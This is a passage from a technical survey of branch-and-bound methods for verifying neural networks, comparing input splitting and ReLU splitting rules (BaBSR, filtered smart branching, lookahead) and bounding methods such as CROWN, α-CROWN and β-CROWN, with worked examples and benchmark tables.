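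Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, argue that gradients are the wrong basis for choosing which input to split. The limit on a derivative may be loose, or the network may reach it only in a tiny part of the box. More fundamentally, the output bounds are loose because the ReLUs are relaxed, and a steep slope doesn't imply much relaxation error. For example, the added term 5·x3 has a smear of 5, the largest of the three, but it is linear and adds no error. ReluVal's monotonicity check would handle this input, but the objection also applies to inputs that fail the check.

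The alternative is to estimate how each cut will change the bounds on the unfixed ReLUs. These bounds come from LPs, and the solver also returns a dual value, or shadow price, for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves. In the LP for a unit's upper bound u, the dual value of the constraint x1 ≤ 1 is therefore the rate at which u falls as that side of the box moves inwards.

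In the first hidden layer, the dual values give these rates directly. In deeper layers, moving a side of the box also changes the earlier triangles, and hence other constraints in the LP, so Rubies-Royo and colleagues compute the rates forward, one layer at a time. The dual values add no noticeable computation if the verifier already solves the LPs, but a verifier that avoids LPs would have to start solving them. On ACAS Xu, the method needed considerably fewer splits than gradient-based selection. On the running network, the rates alone don't favor either input, because the limits on z1 and z2 depend equally on both. x1 is the better choice because of how the output combines the two ReLUs.

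A third method reads the score from the lower bound itself. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the input-splitting mode of α,β-CROWN, which offers both the longest-edge rule and one they call smart branching. The verifier's backward pass ends with a linear function a·x + b that is never above the output on the box. Smart branching cuts the coordinate with the largest value of

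|a_i|·(u_i − l_i).

Smart branching is closely related to the maximum rule. If the verifier kept the same linear function after a cut, the half containing the function's lowest point would keep the same bound, and the bound on the other half would rise by |a_i|(u_i − l_i)/2. The score is twice that rise, so smart branching chooses the same input as the maximum rule would with the old relaxation. It needs no trial cuts, but it has the same weakness as the maximum rule and would also start with x3 in the three-input example. Li and colleagues often prefer it in practice, but note that it doesn't always improve on the longest-edge rule.

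For the running network, the linear function is 0.6 − x1. The table compares the scores for the first cut.

| Rule | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | 2 | 2 | tie |
| BaBSB, minimum | −0.067 | −0.067 | tie |
| BaBSB, maximum | 1.267 | −0.067 | x1 |
| BaBSB, product of gains | 0.556 | 0.111 | x1 |
| ReluVal's smear | 4 | 2 | x1 |
| α,β-CROWN's smart branching | 2 | 0 | x1 |

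### Dependence on the number of inputs

Halving every coordinate of a d-dimensional box once produces 2^d boxes, which is 4 for the running network, 32 for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, and 2^784, or about 10^236, for a 28 by 28 image. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with d in the limit on ReluVal's error, since cutting each coordinate into N parts creates N^d boxes.

Branch and bound doesn't have to cut every coordinate, but in high dimensions a single cut narrows the units' ranges very little. If a first-layer unit weights every input equally and the box has equal sides, halving the range of one of the d inputs narrows the unit's range by a fraction 1/(2d). With two inputs this is 25%, so in the running network the range of z1 shrinks from width 4 to width 3. With 784 inputs it is 0.06%, and the verifier needs many cuts before any ReLU becomes fixed. After each cut,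 each half stays on the list unless its bound is already positive.

BaBSB also takes longer to choose each split. It tries 2d halves, which requires 10 fast bounds for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for the image. Each half also needs its own intermediate bounds for the estimate to reflect the tighter triangles. ReluVal's gradient pass and α,β-CROWN's linear function avoid this extra work by scoring all the inputs together, but they can't make each split more effective.

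ReluVal's own results fit this pattern. On ACAS Xu it was faster than Reluplex on all 15 properties tested, by factors ranging from barely above 1 to more than 24,000. The choice of split explains only part of this gap, because the tools also compute bounds differently and ReluVal can check boxes in parallel on a 16-core server. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by at most 1 unit, and for 721 when the limit was 2. As the limit rose to 5, the share of images proved robust fell quickly towards 0 and timeouts became more common.

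Bunel and colleagues also argue for splitting on more than the inputs because, in a large network, the inputs are only a small fraction of the places where a verifier could split. This argument is weaker than the one about dimension, since input splitting works well on ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. With few inputs, each split changes the bounds on a large share of the hidden units at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a general move towards splitting on ReLUs, particularly for images.

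### Where verifiers still split the input

In 2026 the main use of input splitting is in control, where a network often reads only a few measurements, such as positions, angles and speeds. Li and colleagues give the example of proving that a controller brings a system with two state variables to rest. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If the function's value falls at every step, the system approaches the resting point. The verifier therefore has to show that one number, the function's change over a step plus a fixed fraction of its current value, stays below a tiny tolerance throughout a square of possible states.

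That number depends on the controller, the Lyapunov function and the physics of the system, which may involve sines and products of variables. Neither has a pair of linear states to split on, but their relaxations still tighten as the box shrinks. For a product xy, one linear lower bound is

l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The error of this bound is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is at most the product of the two widths. Halving either range halves the largest possible error, so bisection works for many networks and systems outside the piecewise linear class.

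α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries to prove the property on the whole box. If both attempts fail, it starts cutting. It takes a batch of boxes from a stack, bounds them all together on a graphics processor, and returns two halves for every box it cannot prove. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, so a rule that needs more cuts may still be faster if it can choose them cheaply. The verifier also searches the smaller boxes for counterexamples, and gives no verdict if it runs out of time.

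Input splitting can also show where a property fails. In one ACAS Xu query, ReluVal fixed four of the inputs and varied the distance to the intruder from 400 to 10,000. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn at every distance. ReluVal split the range repeatedly and found no violations up to about 6,402, but the range above that contained violations. These ranges are much easier to interpret than a list of ReLU states, and an engineer can use them to decide where the system needs a different controller.

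Newer verifiers combine cuts in the input with splits inside the network. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) consider a controller whose output changes the system's state, which the controller receives as input at the next step. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, represents all the steps as one large graph. It can split on a unit of the controller or cut a coordinate of the state at any step. Cutting a coordinate tightens the bounds on every part of the dynamics that uses it. A cut at a later step constrains a computed quantity, so the resulting subproblem may be empty, unlike half of an input box.

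*BernBRS* (2026) uses a common score to choose between splitting an input and splitting hidden units. It works backwards from a set of target outputs to the inputs that produce them, for networks with polynomial activations. The score estimates how much each split would reduce the remaining error. If an input scores highest, the method cuts the box in two along that input. If hidden units score higher, it splits on several of them in turn. For each unit, it creates one subproblem for values below a narrow central interval and another for values above, then confines the unit to that interval before splitting the next. With p units this gives at most 2p + 1 subproblems, compared with 3^p for every combination of the three ranges (11 instead of 243 for five units).

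## Splitting on the state of a ReLU

A verifier can also leave the input box alone and split on a hidden unit. It picks an unfixed ReLU with input z and output h, and creates two subproblems:

inactive: z ≤ 0 and h = 0

active: z ≥ 0 and h = z

Every input in the box belongs to at least one part, and inputs with z = 0 belong to both. The ReLU is linear in each part, so the LP no longer needs its triangle. Each split therefore permanently removes one source of error, and once every ReLU has a fixed state, the LP gives the true minimum of the subproblem. If N ReLUs are unfixed at the start, no path in the search tree has more than N splits. Bisection has no such limit, as the corners of the running example showed.

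For a ReLU in the first hidden layer, the boundary z = 0 is a flat cut through the box, usually at an angle to its sides. For a deeper ReLU, the boundary can bend wherever an earlier ReLU changes state. The parts are no longer boxes, so the verifier must add the condition on z as a constraint. An LP solver can handle it directly, but faster methods need another way to enforce it, described in the next section. If the constraint contradicts earlier splits, the LP usually has no solution, and the verifier can then discard the subproblem.

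### Reluplex, Planet and Neurify as search procedures

Reluplex, Planet and Neurify all split ReLUs into these two parts, but they choose the next ReLU differently.

Reluplex looks for a counterexample by assigning a value to every variable and then correcting those values. It first uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to satisfy the linear constraints. Then it corrects the values at a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, which may break a linear constraint again.

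Bunel and colleagues trace the first steps of Reluplex on the toy network −|x1 + x2| with the property y > −5. All values start at 0. A counterexample requires y ≤ −5, so the simplex step sets the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4. Both ReLUs still have an input of 0, so Reluplex repairs the second by raising its input to 4. This input must equal −x1 − x2, so the next simplex step moves both network inputs to −2. The second ReLU is now correct, but the first has an input of −4 and an output of 1.

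More repairs won't find a counterexample here, because y never falls below −4. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU that it has repaired too many times. In branch-and-bound terms, the repairs are a search for an upper bound of 0 or less, and a part whose linear constraints have no solution can be pruned. The repair count also determines which ReLU to split, giving priority to those that repeatedly need repair.

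Planet assigns states to the ReLUs one at a time and checks after each assignment whether the linear constraints still have a solution. According to Bunel and colleagues, it has no rule for choosing which ReLU to assign first. Lu and Kumar describe the choice in both Planet and Reluplex as random, but this description leaves out Reluplex's repair counts.

Like ReluVal, Neurify uses gradients to rank candidates for splitting, but it ranks unfixed ReLUs instead of inputs. It splits first on the ReLUs with the most influence on the output and uses an LP solver to compute bounds.

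Bunel and colleagues built reluBaB to isolate the effect of better bounds. It splits ReLUs as Planet does and uses the same triangle relaxation, but rebuilds every triangle after each split. It chooses which ReLU to split by a deliberately naive rule, taking the first unfixed ReLU in the earliest layer that has one.

### The running example with ReLU splits

On the running network, y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), reluBaB starts by splitting on the first ReLU. The property is again y > −2.6, and the bounds are on g = y + 2.6.

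In the inactive part, h1 is 0 and x1 + x2 is at most 0. The triangle for the second ReLU gives h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so g is at least 0.6. In the active part, h1 equals x1 + x2, and therefore

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = (3x1 + x2)/2 + 1.

The right-hand side reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the bound on g is −0.4, the same as for the whole box. At that corner the first ReLU has an input of 2, the upper end of its range, where its triangle was already exact. All the error comes from the second ReLU, whose input is 0, so fixing the state of the first doesn't reduce it.

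The verifier then splits the active part on the second ReLU. If both ReLUs are active, h1 + h2 is 2x1. If only the first is active, the sum is x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2 in the box, so both parts have a bound of 0.6.

| Subproblem | Lower bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| First inactive | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First active | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both active | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First active, second inactive | 0.6 | 0.6 |

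The proof takes five subproblems, as many as the best proof by splitting the input domain. The first split leaves the global lower bound at −0.4, so this bound alone shows no progress. The split is still necessary, because the LP becomes exact in the active part only after the states of both ReLUs are fixed.

ReLU splitting is far better at finding the exact minimum. All three remaining parts have a bound of 0.6, which equals the output at (1, 0), so the optimiser stops with no gap. Splitting on the inputs took 53 subproblems to narrow the gap to within 0.01.

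### BaBSR: a score for every ReLU from one backward pass

The order of splits matters much more when hundreds of ReLUs are unfixed. Trying every option and bounding both halves, as BaBSB does, would take at least two backward passes per ReLU. BaBSR instead estimates the effect of every split from a single pass.

The estimate starts from Wong and Kolter's lower bound. Take one unfixed ReLU with input limits l and u, and let b be the bias in its input. The backward pass gives it a value ν̂, which is the weight of its output in the current expression with the sign reversed. Write s for the usual slope u/(u − l). The ReLU then contributes two terms to the bound, one for its bias and one for the constant in its sloping upper line:

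−s·ν̂·b + s·l·[ν̂]₊.

Fixing the ReLU as inactive sets its ν to 0, so both terms vanish. Fixing it as active sets ν to ν̂, which leaves −ν̂·b and removes the other term. The changes in the bound are

inactive: s·ν̂·b − s·l·[ν̂]₊

active: (s − 1)·ν̂·b − s·l·[ν̂]₊

BaBSR's score is the absolute value of the smaller change:

|min(s·ν̂·b, (s − 1)·ν̂·b) − s·l·[ν̂]₊|.

The verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score. The formula for each ReLU's score uses only that ReLU's own quantities, and one backward pass computes ν̂ for all the units, so scoring a thousand ReLUs takes about as long as scoring one.

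On the running network, both ReLUs have ν̂ = 1, b = 0, l = −2 and u = 2. The slope is 1/2, so s·l is −1 and each ReLU scores 1. Because the bias is 0, the formula predicts the same gain for both parts of a split. The inactive part does gain 1, rising from −0.4 to 0.6, but the active part gains nothing.

Fixing the first ReLU as active removes its constant term of −1, as estimated. But a full backward pass shows that it also changes ν for this ReLU from 0.5 to 1, and ν̂ for the two network inputs from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). The contribution of the input box falls from −1 to −2, which cancels the gain. In general, changing ν at one unit changes ν and ν̂ in every earlier layer, and the score ignores all those changes. It also ignores the tighter limits that a split can produce in later layers. Bunel and colleagues justify these omissions by observing that, on their data sets, the terms in the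 score usually account for most of the improvement if the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes.

If a ReLU's output has a positive weight, its ν̂ is negative, so the last term is 0 and the smaller of the two estimated changes can't be positive. The score is the absolute value of that change, so it measures how far the bound might fall, which reflects the unit's influence more than the benefit of splitting it. For max(x, 0.5 − x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) + 0.5 − x, the estimated changes are 0.1875 for the inactive part and −0.3125 for the active part, so the score is 0.3125.

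Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, where each unit depends on only a few values from the previous layer, seldom raise the global bound. BaBSR therefore splits in such a layer only when all the other scores are small. When every score is close to 0, it chooses another way, such as picking a random ReLU outside the sparse layers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) gives the fallback as a second score, −s·l·[ν̂]₊. This is the height of the triangle at z = 0 multiplied by the ReLU's weight in the bound, so it measures the looseness that the split removes.

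### Correlated units

The score is least reliable when several units in a layer compute nearly the same thing. Suppose we replace the first ReLU of the running network with ten copies, each with an output weight of −0.15 instead of −1. Each copy scores 0.15, while the other ReLU still scores 1, so BaBSR splits the other ReLU first. But the copies share one input, so fixing the state of one fixes the state of all ten. Together they account for 1.5 units of looseness, more than the ReLU that BaBSR splits first.

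BaBSR also misses much of the benefit when it does split a copy. It sets one limit of that ReLU to 0, then updates the other limits with interval arithmetic and the backward pass. Neither method applies the new constraint to other units in the same layer, so the other nine copies remain unfixed, whereas LPs would find their new limits.

Bunel and colleagues built TwinStream, a set of synthetic networks with highly correlated units in each layer, to study this effect. As a compromise for such networks, their variant BaBSRL recomputes one layer's limits with LPs. This gives the score better limits at later splits and avoids solving LPs for every layer.

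### Learning to imitate strong branching

Integer programming has a more reliable but very slow rule called strong branching, which tries every possible split, computes the real bounds of both parts and keeps the best split. On the smaller digit classifier, trying all 1,226 ReLUs would take 2,452 LPs. At 0.17 seconds per LP, choosing a single split would take about seven minutes.

Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to predict which split strong branching would choose. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node of a graph by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. Here the graph is the network being verified. It has a node for each input, each hidden unit and the output, and its edges carry the trained weights. Each hidden node also receives its limits, its bias and its values in the LP solution.

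The vectors start at zero. In each round, a forward sweep updates them layer by layer to reflect how loose each relaxation is, and a backward sweep adds each unit's effect on later layers. After several rounds, a small scoring network ranks the candidates. Every hidden layer uses the same update functions, so a trained model also works on networks with more or wider layers.

To rank candidates for training, Lu and Kumar measure how much of the distance to a proof a split covers. If the subproblem has a negative lower bound p and the two parts have bounds p₁ and p₂, the measure is

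(min(p₁, 0) + min(p₂, 0) − 2p)/(−2p).

The score is 0 if neither part improves and 1 if the verifier can prune both. On the running network, splitting either ReLU gives 0.5 and cutting the box at x1 = 0 gives about 0.92, although both choices lead to proofs with five subproblems. Strong branching looks only one split ahead, so even a perfect imitation of it would have this weakness.

The training data came from robustness properties of 565 small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For a quarter of the properties that BaBSR could solve in 800 seconds, Lu and Kumar ran a complete search with strong branching. For the others, they made up to ten splits that took little computation to choose, then recorded one decision by strong branching, and repeated this to collect about 20 examples per property. In both cases, strong branching tried only the ReLUs that BaBSR scored highest and a random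 sample from each layer. Training groups the candidates into classes of similar quality, and penalises the model unless a candidate from a better class scores at least 1 higher than one from a worse class.

The model tends to repeat a bad choice, because the new subproblems look much like the old one. If the model's split improves the bound by less than a set threshold, the verifier therefore uses a heuristic that takes little compute for that step. In the online version, the verifier also updates the model after each such correction, which adapts it to the property being verified.

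Lu and Kumar tested the method on 1,666 properties of a robustly trained network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and on 550 properties of two larger networks. They had trained the model only on the first network. The table gives the average time in seconds, then the average number of splits on properties that every method solved.

| Test set | BaBSR | Graph network | With online learning |
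|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 545; 579 | 273; 286 | 209; 253 |
| Medium | 1,370; 1,405 | 592; 583 | 556; 502 |
| Hard | 3,128; 2,494 | 1,577; 995 | 1,369; 814 |
| Wider network | 4,137; 843 | 2,368; 387 | 2,179; 354 |
| Deeper network | 4,016; 417 | 2,309; 209 | 2,220; 199 |

On the hard set, BaBSR ran out of time on 41% of the properties, compared with 22% for the graph network and 18% for the online version. The searches used the same bounding methods, so the difference comes from which ReLU each one split on. The selection of properties may exaggerate this difference somewhat, because Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to set the size of each input box and sorted the properties by how long BaBSR took. The harder sets therefore over-represent properties on which BaBSR happened to choose badly. The tests also left out properties that BaBSR had refuted, so the gains may not carry over to finding counterexamples.

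### Filtered smart branching

De Palma and colleagues set out to get similar results without any training. Their method, filtered smart branching, uses the cheap score only to draw up a short list:

1. Score every unfixed ReLU with one backward pass, using a modified BaBSR score and the fallback score.
2. In each layer, keep the top ReLU under each score.
3. Compute a fast lower bound on both parts for every ReLU on the list.
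4. Split the ReLU whose worse part has the highest bound.

The method takes at most two candidates from each layer, however wide the layer is, so a network with three hidden layers has at most six candidates and twelve parts to bound. For each part, the method computes two backward-pass bounds, Wong and Kolter's and CROWN, and keeps the tighter one. CROWN uses the same upper line for a ReLU as Wong and Kolter's bound, but sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise.

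The new bounds include the effects that BaBSR's score leaves out. On the running network, they are −0.4 and 0.6 for either ReLU, so they show before the split that the bound on one part will not improve.

De Palma and colleagues replace a maximum with a minimum in the modified score and write that this favours splits that improve both parts. But their formula has the opposite sign from the changes derived above, so the new score, as printed, uses the larger of the two estimated changes where BaBSR uses the smaller. Any preference for balanced splits must then come from the last step, which evaluates each ReLU by its worse part.

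De Palma and colleagues report that their splitting rule produces considerably smaller search trees than BaBSR's and is competitive with the graph neural network. Their complete verifier, BaDNB, reduced average verification times on robustness properties by a factor of up to 50. Part of that speedup comes from a faster bounding method that runs on a graphics processor, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of the splitting rule alone. The rule is still the standard choice in α,β-CROWN.

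Splitting also works for networks that are not piecewise linear. With a sigmoid, for example, a verifier can divide the unit's input range into intervals and relax the curve separately on each. This helps if the separate relaxations together admit fewer points than the original relaxation.

### Looking two splits ahead

Filtered smart branching would still have trouble with the running example, where the first split seems useless in one part and helps only after the second split. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate further splits before choosing one. For each ReLU on a short list, the verifier splits on its state, uses an existing heuristic to pick another ReLU in each part, and splits again. It updates the bounds after every simulated split, scores the resulting parts, and undoes the simulated splits and bound updates before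 trying the next candidate. Filtered smart branching is the special case that simulates a single split at every decision.

Simulating two levels of splits for ten ReLUs creates 40 parts at the second level alone, so Davis and colleagues use lookahead only near the top of the tree. A poor split there does the most damage because every later subproblem inherits it.

They added it to two verifiers that measure progress differently. In Marabou, the score counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. If a split fixes a ReLUs in one part and b in the other, its score is

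ab/(a + b + 1).

Fixing five in each part scores about 2.3, while fixing nine and one scores about 0.8, so the formula favours balanced splits. For deeper simulations, the verifier applies the same formula to the scores of the parts, working back up to the original split. In α,β-CROWN, the score measures improvements in the bounds, and the first split's total is its immediate score plus half the combined score of the second-level splits.

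The verifier can also use the simulations to prove facts that hold whichever ReLU it chooses to split. If a ReLU is inactive in every simulated part, it is inactive throughout the current subproblem. Take the extra unit from the previous section, with input h1 + h2 − 2.2, in a second layer of the running network. LP bounds on the whole box allow this input to reach 0.8. Simulating both states of the first ReLU doesn't lower this bound, since h1 + h2 can still reach 3 in the active part. After two levels of simulated splits, h1 + h2 is at most 2 in all four parts, so the input is at most −0.2 and the verifier can fix the unit as inactive without splitting it.

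Davis and colleagues use this deduction in Marabou but call it unsound in α,β-CROWN, because bounds there can become looser after a split. But looser bounds are still valid, so the verifier could in principle keep whichever of the old and new bounds is tighter.

The Marabou tests compared lookahead with two existing rules: BaBSR's and Marabou's own, pseudo-impact, which estimates how much each ReLU contributes to the remaining constraint violations. The table gives the number of queries solved, with a limit of 30 minutes per query.

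| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (regions defined by activation patterns) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (networks used in computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Four digit classifiers | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from NAP, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47. Over all three benchmarks, adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the total solved from 1,192 to 1,228, or about 3%. The NAP result is also sensitive to a depth setting, apparently the number of tree levels that use lookahead. Marabou solved 47 queries with this setting at 5, but only 36 at either 4 or 6.

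On easy queries, the simulations take more time than they save. One NAP query took 2.48 seconds with them instead of 0.22, while a hard NN4Sys query took 66 seconds instead of 538. The deductions about fixed ReLUs didn't change the number of NAP queries solved, but they reduced the average time on NN4Sys from 148 to 115 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead was compared with filtered smart branching on image classifiers, some with more than 14 million parameters. Lookahead chose the splits in the first five rounds, with 15 candidates in each. It solved one more property on two of the six networks and the same number on the other four. On true properties that needed branching, the average speedup ranged from 15% to 24%. When the verifier already simulates one split, simulating a second saves some time but rarely solves additional properties.

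### Inputs or ReLUs

Splitting the input domain becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, but fixing the state of a ReLU moves one of its bounds to 0 however many inputs the network has.

The difficulty of verification with ReLU splitting depends instead on how many ReLUs are unfixed, so a large network can be easy to verify if its input box is small. Lu and Kumar note that widening the box leaves more ReLUs unfixed and makes proofs harder, but that counterexamples become easy to find once the box is wide enough, so the hardest properties have boxes of intermediate width.

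The kinds of split also differ in how much the verifier must recompute. An input cut affects every layer. After a ReLU split, the fast bounding methods update only the later layers, so a split near the output requires little recomputation. The worst case for a ReLU split is the first hidden layer, where the verifier must compute two new bounds for every unit in the later layers. De Palma and colleagues put this at thousands of bounds per subproblem for a medium-sized convolutional network.

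But a verifier that splits ReLUs can skip these updates and still make progress. The five-subproblem proof above could use the original limits of −2 and 2 throughout because each split replaced a triangle with an exact line. Input splitting with the original triangles would never prove the same property, because any box touching the edge x1 = 1 keeps its bound of −0.4, however small the box is. BaDNB therefore computes intermediate bounds only once, for the whole box. De Palma and colleagues found that the time saved outweighed the loss of tightness.

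## Bounding many subproblems at once without an LP solver

BaBSR still solves one LP per subproblem for its final bound. At 0.17 seconds per LP on the smaller digit classifier, it can solve about 21,000 subproblems an hour. LP solvers are also hard to parallelize across the thousands of arithmetic units on a graphics processor (GPU). Xu, Zhang and colleagues saw these two limits as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), they replaced most of the LPs with a backward pass that a GPU can run for hundreds of subproblems at once.

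### Backward substitution

The pass they used is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and co-authors published in 2018. It works backwards from the output and replaces ReLUs with straight lines, as the Wong and Kolter bound does. As before, layer k computes z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k from the previous layer's outputs. If the row vector A_k holds the weights on h_k in the current expression for the bound, and the diagonal matrix D_k holds the slopes of the lines that replace the ReLUs in layer k, one step is

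A_{k−1} = A_k D_k W_k.

The constants accumulate separately. At the input, the result is f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the box. For a box with centre m and half-widths ε_i, the right-hand side has its minimum at a corner, where it equals

a·m − Σ |a_i|ε_i + c.

CROWN differs from the Wong and Kolter bound only in its lower slope α, which is 1 if u ≥ −l and 0 otherwise. This rule can make a bound looser on a smaller box. For f = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 0.9, α is 0 and the bound is the exact minimum, 0. If a split narrows the range to −0.8 to 0.9, α becomes 1 and the bound drops to −0.8. This change in α explains why bounds can loosen after a split, as Davis and colleagues warned.

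### Tuning the slopes

Gradient ascent can find a better α than a fixed rule does. For max(x, 0.5 − x), with x between −1 and 1, the bound depends on α as

0.5 − 0.5α − |2α − 1|.

CROWN's rule sets α to 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. At α = 0, the bound rises by 1.5 per unit of α, so one gradient step of size 1/3 reaches 0.5, the slope that gave the exact minimum of 0.25 earlier. The method that adjusts α by gradient steps is called α-CROWN.

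With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes can only match the LP's bound, but α-CROWN can also tune the slopes that produce the intermediate bounds. Suppose max(x, 0.5 − x) is the input of a ReLU in a second layer. With α = 0, the computed lower bound on that input is −0.5 and the ReLU is unfixed. With α = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.25, so the ReLU is always active and needs no relaxation. An LP built with the lower bound of −0.5 still uses the triangle relaxation for that ReLU. In one test by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN soon gave a tighter bound than the LP built from the initial intermediate bounds. A new LP built from the tuned intermediate bounds gave a slightly tighter bound still.

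Free slopes are also useful for functions other than ReLUs. Akinwande and colleagues bound the physics of a controlled system by a plane over a box. They start with a piecewise linear lower bound L whose values are known at the points p of a grid. For any vector of slopes a, the plane a·x + b lies on or below L if b is the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over the grid points. Because the bound is sound for any a, gradient ascent can improve the slopes, as it does with α.

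### Batches on a graphics processor

The backward pass consists mainly of matrix multiplications. All subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in their limits, fixed states and slopes, so a GPU can process many of them together in one pass. Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 subproblems on their smallest network and 200 on two others. They ran 100 gradient steps for the original problem and at most 10 for each subproblem. They stopped earlier if the bound became positive or no longer improved.

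They also measured the effects of tuning and batching separately. The table gives average times in seconds on robustness properties from the Lu and Kumar test sets, with a limit of one hour. All four versions use BaBSR's score to choose splits.

| Version | Easy | Hard | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LPs | 522 | 2,875 | 2,855 |
| Batches, slopes not tuned | 587 | 3,014 | 2,999 |
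| Tuned slopes, one split at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 12 | 634 | 82 |

Batching alone was slower than BaBSR because the loose bounds left too many subproblems open. Tuning alone gave a 2- to 10-fold speedup, and adding batching gave a further 2- to 8-fold speedup. Even on a single CPU core without a GPU, the full method was much faster than BaBSR.

The new method's bounds are less precise than the LP's, so its search is larger. On the hard properties, it created an average of 96,755 branches, compared with 1,843 for BaBSR, but it timed out on 13% of the properties, while BaBSR timed out on 35%. Another GPU method, based on Lagrangian decomposition, was about as fast on the hard set but took almost three times as long on the deeper network.

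### The missing split constraint

Fixing a ReLU's state in a subproblem makes the ReLU linear and restricts the inputs to those that put it in that state. CROWN uses the linearity but not the input restriction.

For example, suppose f = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.5 with x between −1 and 1. A verifier doesn't need to split here, because both ReLU outputs are at least 0 and the LP for the whole box already proves that f is positive. But splitting both ReLUs removes the relaxation error, which leaves only the effect of the split constraints. When the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, f equals x + 0.5. Both states require x to be at least 0, so the minimum is 0.5. CROWN ignores this constraint and minimises x + 0.5 over the whole box, so it returns −0.5, at x = −1, which is outside this part. Further ReLU splits can't correct the bound, because both ReLUs are already fixed.

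Xu and colleagues use a similar example to prove that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete. Two ReLUs receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. If the first is inactive and the second is active, x must be 0. But the backward pass gives the function −x, whose minimum over the input range is −1, so this bound is too low to prove that the output is at least 0.

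This problem does not arise in the running example. In each subproblem, the linear function has a lowest point that satisfies the split constraints, so ignoring them does not change the minimum.

To restore completeness, Xu and colleagues kept the LP as a fallback. When the list of open subproblems reached 12,000, their verifier solved an LP for each one. If the LP proved a subproblem or showed it was empty, the verifier also solved the parent's LP, since success there removes every subproblem below it.

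### A multiplier for each split

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built the split constraints into the backward pass. In the example above, the constraint is x ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term −βx is never positive where the constraint holds, so adding it can only lower the function there. The minimum of

x + 0.5 − βx

over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the part where x ≥ 0. It equals 0.5 − |1 − β|. With β = 0 this is CROWN's −0.5, and with β = 1 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. With β = 2 it falls back to −0.5, which is a poor bound but still a valid one.

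The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, which charges a price for violating a constraint instead of enforcing it. An active split on a unit with input z adds −βz to the bound, and an inactive split adds +βz. For a deeper unit, z isn't a linear function of the network's input, so the method adds the term when the pass reaches that unit's layer and then continues the substitution. Let S_k be a diagonal matrix with −1 for each active split in layer k, +1 for each inactive split and 0 elsewhere. The step becomes

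A_{k−1} = (A_k D_k + β_kᵀ S_k) W_k.

For a box with centre m and half-width ε in every coordinate, the best bound is the solution of

maximise a·m + c + (Pᵀm + q)·β − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The vector a and the constant c come from the pass without multipliers, while P and q record how each multiplier changes them. All four depend on α. In the example with one multiplier, a = 1, c = 0.5, P = −1, q = 0, m = 0 and ε = 1, which gives 0.5 − |1 − β| again.

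This is the dual of the LP with triangles and split constraints. With the best α and β and the same intermediate bounds, it has the same value as the LP. Wang and colleagues optimise it by projected gradient ascent. Each step moves α and β along the gradient, which automatic differentiation computes, and then resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted one. The search can stop after any number of steps, because all permitted values of α and β give a valid bound.

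The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect an empty subproblem. Suppose one split requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and another requires x ≤ 0. With equal multipliers, the two terms add up to −β(x − 0.5) + βx = 0.5β, which grows without limit as β increases. The bound eventually becomes positive whatever the rest of the network computes, and the verifier discards the subproblem. With this test, β-CROWN no longer needs an LP to be complete.

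In principle, the verifier could also tune separate slopes and multipliers for every intermediate bound in every subproblem. With L layers of d units each, that requires on the order of L²d² variables. Sharing them within a layer reduces the number to about L²d.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 robustness properties each. The table gives average times in seconds and the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit.

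| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LPs | 2,368; 36% | 2,871; 49% | 2,751; 39% |
| Fast and Complete | 695; 17% | 496; 9% | 106; 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's score | 226; 6% | 118; 3% | 6.1; 0% |
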